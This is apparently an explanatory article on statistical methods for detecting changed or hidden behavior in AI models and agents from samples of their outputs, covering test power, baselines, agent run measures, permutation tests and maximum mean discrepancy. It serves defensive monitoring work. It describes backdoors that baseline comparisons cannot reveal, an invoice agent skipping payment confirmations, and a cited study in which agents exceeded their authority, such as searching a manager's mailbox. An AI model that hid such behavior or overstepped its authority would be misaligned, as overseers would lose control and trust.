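# Detecting Changed or Hidden Behavior in AI Systems from the Distribution of Their Outputs

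## From judging outputs to comparing distributions

A language model continues text one piece at a time, choosing each piece partly at random, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or a payment system, also vary from run to run. Distributional monitoring compares samples of a system's outputs to see whether their probabilities differ, for instance between last month and today or between two versions. Businesses that build on another company's model have reason to do this because, as *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out, providers may compress a model, watermark its text or train it further, possibly without notifying users. Safety researchers can also use it to look for harmful behavior that a model might show rarely or only under some condition.

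People usually check a model by judging its outputs one at a time. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes a move from asking whether an answer is good to asking whether the system's behavior has changed. Besides the model, Xie lists the retrieval system that fetches documents, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy as possible causes of a change. Faults in the serving software can also change behavior, as they did with Anthropic's Claude models in 2025.

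### Why the same request gets different answers

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then makes a weighted random draw, adds the drawn token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. A setting called the temperature controls the draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

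$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose probabilities at $T = 1$ are 75% and 25%, or odds of 3 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 9 to 1, so the likelier token comes up 90% of the time. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds, so the likelier token comes up 63% of the time. As $T$ approaches 0, the likelier token's probability approaches 100%. Developers can also exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus (top-p) sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this intended randomness from unintended randomness that comes from the system running the model and persists at temperature 0.

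Unintended randomness is larger than one might guess. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that an Alibaba model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round when they add, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order depends on how many requests the server processes together, which varies with other users' traffic. When Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on the load, all 1,000 answers were identical, though generation was slower.

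*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examined token probabilities in four models from different companies. Run-to-run variation was significant for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for tokens near 0 or 1. Because the probabilities vary slightly between runs, a very sensitive comparison could in principle detect a difference caused by a busy server rather than a new model.

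Testers often cannot turn off even the intended randomness. Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A developer-forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message in which an OpenAI model rejects any temperature except the default of 1.

### What an output distribution is

For a given input, the output distribution is the set of probabilities with which the system gives each possible output. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, write it as

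$$p_x(y) = P(Y_x = y)$$

where $x$ is the input and $Y_x$ the random output that the system returns for it. For a piece of text, this probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. For an agent, $y$ can be the record of a whole run, tool calls included.

Nobody can write such a distribution out in full. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and Gao and colleagues give 250 tokens as a common length for a long answer. The number of possible answers of that length has more than 1,270 digits. A tester therefore works from samples, and one output from each side is not enough. Rauba and colleagues criticize the common habit of asking once, altering something and asking again, because each answer is a single draw, and two draws can differ even when nothing has been altered. Two identical answers can also come from quite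 different distributions.

### An agent that skips a confirmation

Suppose an agent that pays invoices should ask a person to confirm each payment, but skips asking in 1% of runs. After an update, the rate rises to 3%. The operator knows neither rate and wants to find out whether anything has changed. For this purpose, each run has only two outcomes, skipped or asked.

The null hypothesis is that runs from before and after the update come from the same distribution. A two-sample test is a rule for deciding, from one sample of each, whether to reject that hypothesis. The sample from the trusted period is the baseline. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability that the test reports a change when there is none. The probability that it misses a change of a given size is β, and its power, 1 − β, is the probability that it detects that change. With a fixed amount of data, lowering one of these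 error rates raises the other. *A note on statistical and biological communication* sets out the typical approach, which is to fix α first and then collect enough data to lower β.

Total variation distance measures how far apart the two versions of the agent are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. With two outcomes, calculating it takes one subtraction. The old agent skips with probability 0.01 and the new one with 0.03, so the distance is 0.02. The same measure works on more varied answers. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) applies it to a question that a model most often answered with the album *The Dark Side of the Moon*. When the prompt asked for a reply in 20 words, every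 sampled answer named that album. The distance from the original distribution was 0.1, because a tenth of the original answers had named something else.

The distance also limits how reliable a test based on one observation can be. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove that for any test based on a single draw, the false-alarm rate and the probability of a miss add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance. For the invoice agent, that minimum is 0.98. Raising the alarm whenever the run skips the question gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 97%, which add up to 0.98, so no other rule can have a lower total. If the operator tolerates a false-alarm rate of 5%, the power from one run is at most 7%. Ignoring the run and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time would give a power of 5%.

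Repetition helps because the number of skips in a long series of runs varies less, in proportion, than the outcome of one. A hundred runs are still too few. An agent that has not changed will skip three or more times in about 8% of such series, and an agent whose rate has tripled will skip once or never in about 19% of them. For planning the number of runs, *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a standard approximation for comparing two proportions:

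$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the size of each sample, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The z-values come from the normal distribution: 1.960 for a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.842 for 80% power. With $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.03$,

$$n = \frac{\left(1.960\sqrt{0.0392} + 0.842\sqrt{0.0390}\right)^2}{0.02^2} \approx 768$$

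So the operator needs about 770 runs from before the update and 770 from after it, and can expect roughly 8 skips in one sample and 23 in the other. Even then the test misses the change one time in five. A false-alarm rate of 1% with 99% power would take about 2,350 runs per sample. The size of the change matters still more, because its square stands in the denominator:

| Skip rate before and after | Runs needed in each sample (5% false alarms, 80% power) |
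|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 |
| 1% and 5% | 285 |
| 1% and 10% | 100 |

These are planning figures. The normal approximation is rough when a sample contains only about eight relevant events. The formula also assumes that runs are independent and that the operator fixes the sample size beforehand and tests once. Checking after every batch and stopping at the first alarming result will push the false alarm rate far above 5%.

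A test that finds no difference has not shown that the two versions are the same. With 100 runs per sample, it has less than a 20% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, so the operator should expect a negative result whether or not that rise has occurred. A negative result also applies only to what the test measured. Rauba and colleagues, whose test compares the meanings of texts, interpret a negative result as no detectable shift in meaning under their measure, not as proof that the distributions are identical. Similarly, a count of skipped confirmations would not show whether the agent had begun to pay the wrong suppliers.

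### What each kind of monitoring misses

A per-output monitor judges each output or action separately and flags the bad ones. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a commercial example in which safety classifiers, including one for biology and one for cybersecurity, can decline an individual request and name the policy area concerned. The main advantage of such a monitor is that it needs only one case to detect a problem. If the invoice agent sends the company's passwords to an outside address, a monitor that recognizes the act can flag it the first time, and can stop it if the check runs before the action.

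Comparing samples is nearly useless against such an act. If it occurs once in the 770 later runs and never in the 770 baseline runs, the comparison gives almost no evidence of a change, because a lone case would land in the later sample half the time even if the agent had always had the same tiny chance of doing it. Yet that one case may be disastrous. Participants in the research behind *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare sets of model outputs, regarded outliers as rare but disproportionately important for reliability and safety.

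In the opposite failure, no single output is bad. For example, a shopping assistant might recommend each of two equally good printers half the time, then recommend one maker's printer 55% of the time after an update. Each recommendation is still reasonable, so neither a person nor a monitor checking outputs one at a time would detect the change, however good the monitor is. Comparing samples from before and after the update can reveal the bias, and by the formula above this takes about 1,570 recommendations per sample. That is twice as many as were needed to detect the skipped confirmations, even though the total variation distance is larger (0.05 against 0.02), because a rate near 50% fluctuates much more from sample to sample than a rate near 1%.

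Less contrived examples of such shifts are easy to find. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that a model under an unchanged public name may become more cautious but less informative, or warmer but more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree). A user who gets only cautious answers loses information, even though a single cautious answer is not a fault.

Skipped confirmations call for both per-output monitoring and distributional comparison. A monitor can flag individual skips, and an operator may well want to know about each one. A single flag can't show that skips have become three times as common, but the operator can count the flags over many runs and compare the counts in a distributional test. Those counts will still omit any skips the monitor misses.

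### Where among the inputs a change lies

So far the skip rate has been a single number for the whole agent. Real changes affect different inputs, and how hard a change is to find depends at least as much on which inputs it affects as on its size.

Some changes to a model affect its responses to nearly all inputs. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than its predecessor at the same effort setting, whatever the task. Further training can also have unintended effects that are just as broad. Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on computer code and then had it continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. The training had changed these continuations too, enough for their test to detect the difference more than half the time after a single pass through the training data. A tester can detect changes this broad with almost any prompts, though the choice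 of prompts affects how many samples the test needs.

A change that affects only one kind of input is harder to detect, because the unaffected inputs dilute it. Suppose the invoice agent's skip rate rises from 1% to 3% only for invoices in foreign currency, which make up a tenth of its work. The overall rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, and by the formula, detecting that takes about 42,700 runs per sample. On foreign invoices alone, 770 would be enough. An operator who does not know where to look could test ten kinds of invoice separately, with 770 runs of each. That makes 7,700 runs per sample, less than a fifth of the 42,700, though ten tests also give ten chances of a false alarm. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method, which gives the original and altered models the same prompts and compares them within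 groups of related prompts, on the grounds that the effects of an alteration can be subtle and depend on context.

Other behavior has been there from the start and appears only under a trigger, the condition that sets it off. If somebody deliberately trained the trigger and the response into the model, the pair is a backdoor. Suppose the invoice agent has skipped the confirmation for invoices from one particular supplier since its first day. The baseline then contains the behavior too. For every input, the distribution before the update equals the distribution after it, so the total variation distance is 0 and a test will report a change only at its false-alarm rate, no matter how many runs it uses. The operator needs either a baseline from a system without the backdoor or a comparison between different inputs instead of different dates.

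Records of real use can add to the confusion because the inputs may change as well as the system. Suppose the backdoored agent skips only for that supplier, whose invoices grow from 1% to 3% of the total. The skip rate in the payment records then rises from 1% to 3%, just as it did for the agent altered by an update, although the backdoored agent has not changed. An operator can separate the two cases with a probe set, a fixed collection of prompts or tasks on which they run the system repeatedly. On the same invoices as before, the altered agent skips more often than it used to, while the backdoored agent's rate stays the same, at zero if none of the invoices comes from that supplier.

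## Choosing what to measure and collecting a baseline

Before the first run, an operator who wants to notice changes in the invoice agent has to decide where the baseline comes from, which tasks go into the probe set, what to record about each output and how many samples to take. Mistakes are hard to repair later because the old system may be gone. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared text from five OpenAI models, but four of them were no longer available by January 2024, so nobody can now collect a larger baseline from those four.

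### What each baseline can prove

If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior), a tester can run the model and compare its outputs with those of a company that claims to serve the same model. A difference shows that the company's service has a different output distribution from the published model. Gao and colleagues made this comparison for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and found that the outputs of 11 of 31 services differed from those produced with Meta's weights. The comparison does not identify the cause of a difference, which could be compression, a watermark or a software error. A match would not show that a service is safe, because any backdoor in the published weights would also be in the baseline.

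The weights of GPT and Claude models are not public, so customers have to compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. This can show that something changed between two dates, but not that the service was working properly on the first date. If the provider had switched to a compressed model a week before the baseline was collected, later samples would still match the baseline.

A baseline is more useful if somebody examined the system when it was collected. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical regulator that certifies a model after extensive safety tests, then checks regularly that the public service still behaves like the certified version. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes conditions for the baselines of agents in banks. The prompts must cover the agent's documented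 tasks, including edge cases, and the records must not vary too much. The riskiest agents need at least 500 records, and people must read at least a tenth of them. Even so, reading 50 records leaves about a 60% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of records.

Other providers of the same model can also serve as a reference. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares each provider with the pooled outputs of all the others. This can identify an outlier without access to the weights, but it would miss a change that reached all providers together.

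When the monitoring system built by Leshin and colleagues detects a change, it adopts the newest sample as its baseline. This suits a planned update, but after an unexplained change it could make harmful behavior the new baseline, so an operator should also keep the original one.

### Raw text, linguistic features and behavior scores

The most general approach is to compare the texts themselves. A test that counts identical answers can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but Gao and colleagues point out that a small sample of long answers may contain no duplicates at all. They had more success comparing answers by partial similarity, using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. Leshin and colleagues keep only the first token of each answer, which makes their 800 requests per check cheap, but such a check could miss a change that appears only later in the answers.

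Linguistic features summarize a text in a few numbers. Dima and colleagues used LIWC, a program that scores texts with a dictionary of 6,400 entries, along with a sentiment scorer and two measures of vocabulary diversity. They had each OpenAI model write 2,000 fictional reviews, among other texts, and compared the distribution of each feature. They argue that such comparisons could reveal an attack in which hidden instructions make a model's replies more positive or negative overall while each reply still looks normal.

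Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent features, each tested at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dima and colleagues therefore divide the permitted rate by the number of tests, which here would leave 0.25% for each. Feature names can also mislead. LIWC's "Authentic" score comes from studies of deception in people, so a fall in a model's score shows that its style has changed, not that it has begun to lie.

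A behavior score measures one property that the tester cares about. Richter and colleagues use a function that rates the answer to a prompt from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. In one experiment, they removed the safety training from three small models in stages. With up to 2,000 samples, their test detected even the least altered versions of the Llama model almost 80% of the time. An alarm from such a test is easy to interpret, and the tester can set a tolerance so that trivial shifts in toxicity do not trigger one.

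But a coarse score misses changes in anything it doesn't measure. For example, a model could answer 80% of questions correctly both before and after an update but fail on different ones. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing scores that measure the failures they fear most and adding a general comparison of texts to look for other changes.

The scorer itself can also change, especially if it is another hosted model. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this by mixing in fixed items that people have already labeled. Because these items stay the same, a shift in their scores indicates a change in the scoring model rather than in the monitored system. Saving the raw outputs also helps, because the operator can then score old and new outputs with the same version of the scorer.

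### Prompts, samples and settings

Gao and colleagues took 25 random passages from Wikipedia in five languages and sampled an average of 10 continuations per passage. With those 250 samples from each side, their best test had a median power of 77.4% against compression and watermarking. Richter and colleagues spread their samples over hundreds of prompts. Repeating a few prompts measures behavior on those prompts precisely, but using more varied prompts gives a better chance of including the inputs that a change affects. The operator of the invoice agent would want the probe set to include foreign currencies, new suppliers and unusually large sums, even if these are rare in daily work. Testers can also search for prompts that are especially sensitive to small changes.

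Some tasks give much noisier results than others. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical evaluations of a coding agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 varied. By the sample-size formula used for the invoice agent, detecting a fall from 100% to 90% on a stable task takes about 75 runs per sample, compared with about 390 for a fall from 50% to 40% on a variable task. Detecting deterioration therefore takes fewer runs on tasks the agent always passes, though these tasks can't show an improvement.

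The tester should hold the system prompt, tools, length limit and sampling settings fixed, and reset an agent's files and databases to the same state before each run. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends also fixing and recording the provider, model version, numerical precision, batch size and hardware. Customers of a hosted model usually cannot control precision, so the paper advises them to rely more on regular checks.

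It is usually better to test a system at the settings used in daily operation than at temperature 0. Temperature 0 reduces randomness, but it can also change how the system behaves. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview on 500 software tasks, and it solved 31.4% of them at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Gao and colleagues add that always taking the most likely token shows only whether that token has changed, and misses changes in the rest of the distribution.

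### Describing a run of an agent

An agent may make dozens of tool calls in one run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes each run by whether it succeeded, how often the agent took each type of action, the order of the actions and the resources used. It compares the frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two runs contain the same actions in the same proportions and 1 if they have no action in common. To compare order, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence.

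Suppose the invoice agent normally checks the supplier, checks the budget, asks for confirmation and pays. In one later run it does the two checks in reverse order, and in another it skips the confirmation:

| Difference from the normal run | Frequency divergence | Order distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two checks in reverse order | 0 | 0.50 |
| No confirmation | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The harmless swap changes the order measure more than the missing confirmation does. Such swaps are common. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) notes that two valid runs may read independent pieces of information in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task and found that agents were much more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. An order measure therefore varies a lot even when the agent's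 behavior hasn't meaningfully changed, so a direct behavior score, such as whether the agent asked before paying, will often be more useful.

These measures also show how consistent an agent is, but an inconsistent agent has not necessarily changed, because its runs may vary in the same way every month. To detect a change, the operator has to check whether runs from different months differ more from each other than runs from the same month do.

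### Why runs count and steps do not

Suppose the operator records 50 runs of 20 steps each and marks every step that uses an unusual tool. That gives 1,000 marked steps, but steps in the same run share an invoice and a history. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that a tool call off the usual path makes further departures in the same run more likely. Statisticians describe this dependence with the intraclass correlation, which *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses to compare agent configurations. Applied to steps within runs, it is

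$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between runs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between runs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within runs}}}$$

If every pair of steps in a run has correlation $\rho$, the variance of an average over $m$ steps is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent steps. Dividing the number of steps by this factor gives the number of independent steps that would carry the same information. With 50 runs, 20 steps per run and a correlation of 0.2,

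$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{50 \times 20}{1 + 19 \times 0.2} = \frac{1000}{4.8} \approx 208$$

Doubling the length of each run to 40 steps raises the effective sample size only to 227, and no length can raise it above 250, whereas doubling the number of runs raises it to 417. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that if observations within a group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, the ordinary formula applies.

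Ignoring the correlation produces false alarms. In this example, a test that treats the 1,000 steps as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2, which raises the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 37%. The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as its share of unusual tool calls, and compare runs.

Runs can also fall into groups with correlated results. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of coding agents, measured correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between sessions in the same software repository. At a correlation of 0.155, 20 sessions in one repository provide about as much information as five sessions in separate repositories. Giving both versions of an agent the same tasks removes much of this problem if the operator only wants to know whether behavior on those tasks has changed. The problem remains if the operator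 wants to generalize to other tasks.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines many features of agent runs into a single number, the Agent Stability Index. It has 12 components in four groups, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs in meaning; similarity of written reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
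| Tool use | 0.25 | Frequency of each tool; order of calls; values passed to tools |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; adherence to roles |
| Behavioral boundaries | 0.20 | Output length; new types of error; rate of human intervention |

The first 20 interactions form the baseline. Rath then calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and declares drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

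All the evidence for the index comes from simulation. Rath modeled 847 workflows, and task success was 50.6% in systems that drifted, compared with 87.3% in stable ones. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and do not measure how often real agents drift. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a later compendium of agent measures, nevertheless lists the index as a framework for quantifying drift.

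Rath does not report how often an unchanged agent falls below 0.75, and without that rate the threshold cannot support an alarm. Requiring three low windows in a row does not supply the rate, and it protects less against false alarms because rolling windows overlap. If each window starts one interaction after the last, three in a row share 48 interactions, so a low value in the first makes low values in the next two very likely. If the windows were separate and an unchanged agent fell below the threshold in 5% of them, three in a row would all be low only about once in 8,000 times. The baseline is also small, at 20 interactions. An agent that skips confirmation 1% of the time will show no skips in 82% of such baselines, so its first skip afterwards may look like new behavior.

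The weighting can also hide serious changes. A single component contributes at most 0.10 to the index, and Rath's simulated agents start at about 0.94. If one component fell from 1 to 0, the index would still be at least 0.84, which would not trigger an alarm. The 12 components may well be worth recording, but an operator should examine each one separately and measure how much it varies when nothing has changed.

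Rath's case for looking beyond outcomes is stronger. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that steadily approves 73% of credit applications but has begun to approve them for different reasons, which somebody could exploit. A test of the approval rate would miss this change, so they track the agent's written reasoning, although they acknowledge that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

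Actions are firmer evidence, and task outcomes don't always reveal them. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents tasks with a tempting but unauthorized shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks but exceeded its authority in 57% of runs. These rates come from tasks designed to tempt the agent, and "drift" in the title means exceeding authority within a run, not changing over time. The results still show that an operator who recorded only task success could miss a large change in behavior.

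*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a similar contrast for agents on shopping, customer support and coding tasks. The pass rate stayed at 100%, so a pass/fail test detected no change, while a test on features of the run records reported changes 86% of the time. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the same test flags an unchanged agent. Because a different action does not by itself show that anything important has changed, *DriftGuard* (2026) measures changes in an agent's actions separately from their effects on security and task completion.

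### Variation caused by the server

Other users' traffic can change an answer even at temperature 0, as it did with the answers about Richard Feynman. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that even when a model always picks the most likely token, its outputs differ between two common 16-bit number formats on identical hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy and answer length both changed when the type or number of processors or the batch size changed. Calculating in 32 bits reduced this variation considerably.

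Providers could prevent other users' traffic from affecting a model's outputs, but doing so slows responses. *CoRun* (2026) calls a computation batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever other requests the server processes with it. In measurements by *BlockLock* (2026), batch-invariant software more than doubled the response time, while a method that keeps the shape of each batch fixed added about 5% to 7%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), deterministic operation is still used mostly for debugging and verification, so customers of a hosted model will probably see some variation.

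Variation that depends on server load is part of the system's normal output distribution, so the baseline should include it. A baseline collected on one quiet Sunday might differ from Monday's outputs even if the model hasn't changed. Collecting over several days and at different hours avoids this, but it raises the risk that the model changes partway through and the baseline mixes two versions.

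A lasting change of hardware or software counts as behavioral drift if it changes the output distribution, even though the model's weights may be the same. In December 2025, the system built by Leshin and colleagues raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Some services change so often that a baseline is out of date almost as soon as the tester has collected it. In November 2025, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the service run by the model's developer, Moonshot, showed no change.

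### Comparing the unchanged system with itself

An A/A test shows how much variation to expect when nothing has changed. The tester collects two samples from the same system, treats one as the baseline and the other as the later sample, and runs the full comparison, where any alarm is a false alarm.

Bjarnason and colleagues in effect ran a large A/A test. They took three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings, and evaluated each of the 12 combinations ten times on the same 500 software tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores varied even at temperature 0.

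Several combinations had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which means two evaluations of an unchanged agent will differ by more than 4 points about 5% of the time. An operator who evaluates once before and once after an update therefore has little reason to worry about a 3-point drop. Averaging ten evaluations on each side lowers this 4-point threshold to about 1.3 points, but requires 10,000 runs at 500 tasks per evaluation.

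The A/A samples must have the same sizes as the samples in the real comparison. Narayanan and Nagaraj demonstrate this in a simulation that compares the average of 500 baseline records with the average of the latest 100. The random error in this comparison grows with 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. Splitting the baseline into two halves of 250 gives only 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, so a threshold based on the halves is too low. That threshold flagged unchanged agents in the highest risk tier about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. When they redrew samples of 500 and 100 from the baseline, the threshold was right, and none of the ten unchanged agents in the simulation set off an alarm.

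A single A/A test without an alarm is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. Richter and colleagues repeated theirs 24 times for each of three models, using new random seeds, and reported false-alarm rates below 5%, consistent with their test's mathematical guarantee. For a method without such a guarantee, a tester would need 59 independent A/A comparisons without an alarm to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Repeatedly splitting one large baseline requires fewer outputs, but if the tester collected them all in one afternoon, the splits will not show how much the service varies from day to day.

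## Comparing two samples of outputs

Two samples of outputs nearly always differ a little, even when the system hasn't changed. Before interpreting a difference between the baseline and a later sample, a tester needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. For a single rate, such as the share of skipped confirmations, a textbook formula can be used to calculate this. Such formulas rarely fit whole texts and agent runs, so testers often use a permutation test, which estimates the effect of chance from the samples themselves.

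### Shuffling the labels

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect outputs from both versions on the same prompts, and label each output "baseline" or "later".
2. Calculate a distance between the two groups.
3. Shuffle the labels at random, calculate the distance between the new groups, and repeat this many times.
4. Count the shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the real one.

With $B$ shuffles, of which $c$ gave a distance at least as large as the real one, Rauba and colleagues calculate the p-value as

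$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

The added 1s count the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. If the system has not changed, the labels are arbitrary, and the real arrangement is no more likely than a shuffled one to give an unusually large distance. Raising the alarm when $p$ is at most 5% therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, whichever distance measure the tester chose.

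Suppose a tester compares the lengths of three baseline answers and three later ones, and every later answer is longer than every baseline answer. There are 20 ways to divide six answers into two groups of three, and two of them are this extreme, the actual division and the one with the groups swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%. This is the lowest possible p-value with three answers per side, so the test can never detect a change at the 5% level. With five answers per side there are 252 divisions, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.8%.

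The number of shuffles sets another limit, on how small a p-value can be. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which tests a different way of comparing models, uses 100 shuffles when it reproduces the method of Gao and colleagues. By the formula above, its p-values there cannot be below 1/101, or about 1%. That is low enough for one test at the 5% level, but a tester who divides the 5% among 20 features needs p-values of 0.25% or less, which requires at least 399 shuffles.

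What the tester shuffles also matters. Rauba and colleagues shuffle the outputs and then recalculate the similarities between them, because similarities that involve the same output are correlated and shuffling them directly would give a wrong p-value. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' tool choices, shuffles labels only among answers to the same prompt, so that every shuffled group keeps the same mix of prompts. For agents, the tester should shuffle whole runs rather than single steps, since the steps of one run depend on each other.

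A p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed if the two samples come from the same distribution. People often misread it as the probability that the samples come from the same distribution, which is how Dima and colleagues describe it. Suppose one check in 100 follows a real change, and the test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. In 1,000 checks, it will raise about 8 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so most alarms will be false even though each has a p-value below 5%.

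### Maximum mean discrepancy

The test still needs a distance. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outputs are. If the system has changed, outputs from the same version should on average resemble each other more than outputs from different versions do. With $y$ and $y'$ for two independent outputs from the baseline distribution $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ for two from the later distribution $Q$,

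$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where $k$ is the kernel and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random draws.

Take one prompt with two possible answers, A and B. The baseline system gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the later system gives them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. An exact-match kernel scores 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise, so each average is the probability that two answers match:

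| Pair of answers | Probability of a match |
|---|---|
| Both from the baseline | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 |
| Both from the later system | 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 |
| One from each | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 |

The result is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. For this kernel, Wang and colleagues use a shortcut, which is to add up the squared differences between the probabilities, here 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Gao and colleagues call the 0.08 itself the MMD, while Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, take the square root, which is 0.28, so a reader comparing values from different papers needs to check which definition each one uses.

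In practice the tester doesn't know the probabilities, so they average the kernel over pairs of sampled outputs, without pairing any output with itself. Suppose ten outputs from each side match the true rates, with nine As and one B in the baseline sample and seven As and three Bs in the later one. The estimated distance is 0.013, and about 58% of shuffles give a distance at least that large, so these samples are no evidence of a change. With 100 outputs per side in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 would give a distance at least as large as the one between the original samples.

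Most tests use many prompts, compare answers only with other answers to the same prompt, and average the results. This can detect changes that a comparison of overall rates would miss. If answer A becomes more common on one prompt and less common on another, its overall rate may stay the same, but both shifts increase the MMD because the differences are squared.

With a fixed query budget, sampling each prompt more often usually increases a test's power more than adding prompts does, as long as the change affects all prompts about equally. The chance variation in one prompt's estimate falls in proportion to the number of samples, but averaging over more prompts reduces it only in proportion to the square root of their number. Wang and colleagues had 36 models choose among interchangeable tools. With 10 tasks and 25 samples per task, their test distinguished 98.9% of model pairs. With 60 tasks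 and 5 samples per task, it distinguished only 68.6%, despite using more queries. Adding prompts does improve coverage, which matters because a change may affect only some prompts.

### How the kernel determines what a test can detect

A test can detect only differences that its kernel registers. Suppose the kernel scores two programs as similar when both pass a set of automatic checks or both fail. The MMD is then zero whenever the pass rates are equal, even if the later model fails in a completely different way. Gao and colleagues compare three kernels that look at the text itself:

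| Kernel | What it counts | Detects every difference, given enough samples? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether two answers are identical | Yes |
| All-substrings | Every piece of text that two answers share, of any length | Yes |
| Hamming | Positions at which two answers have the same token | No |

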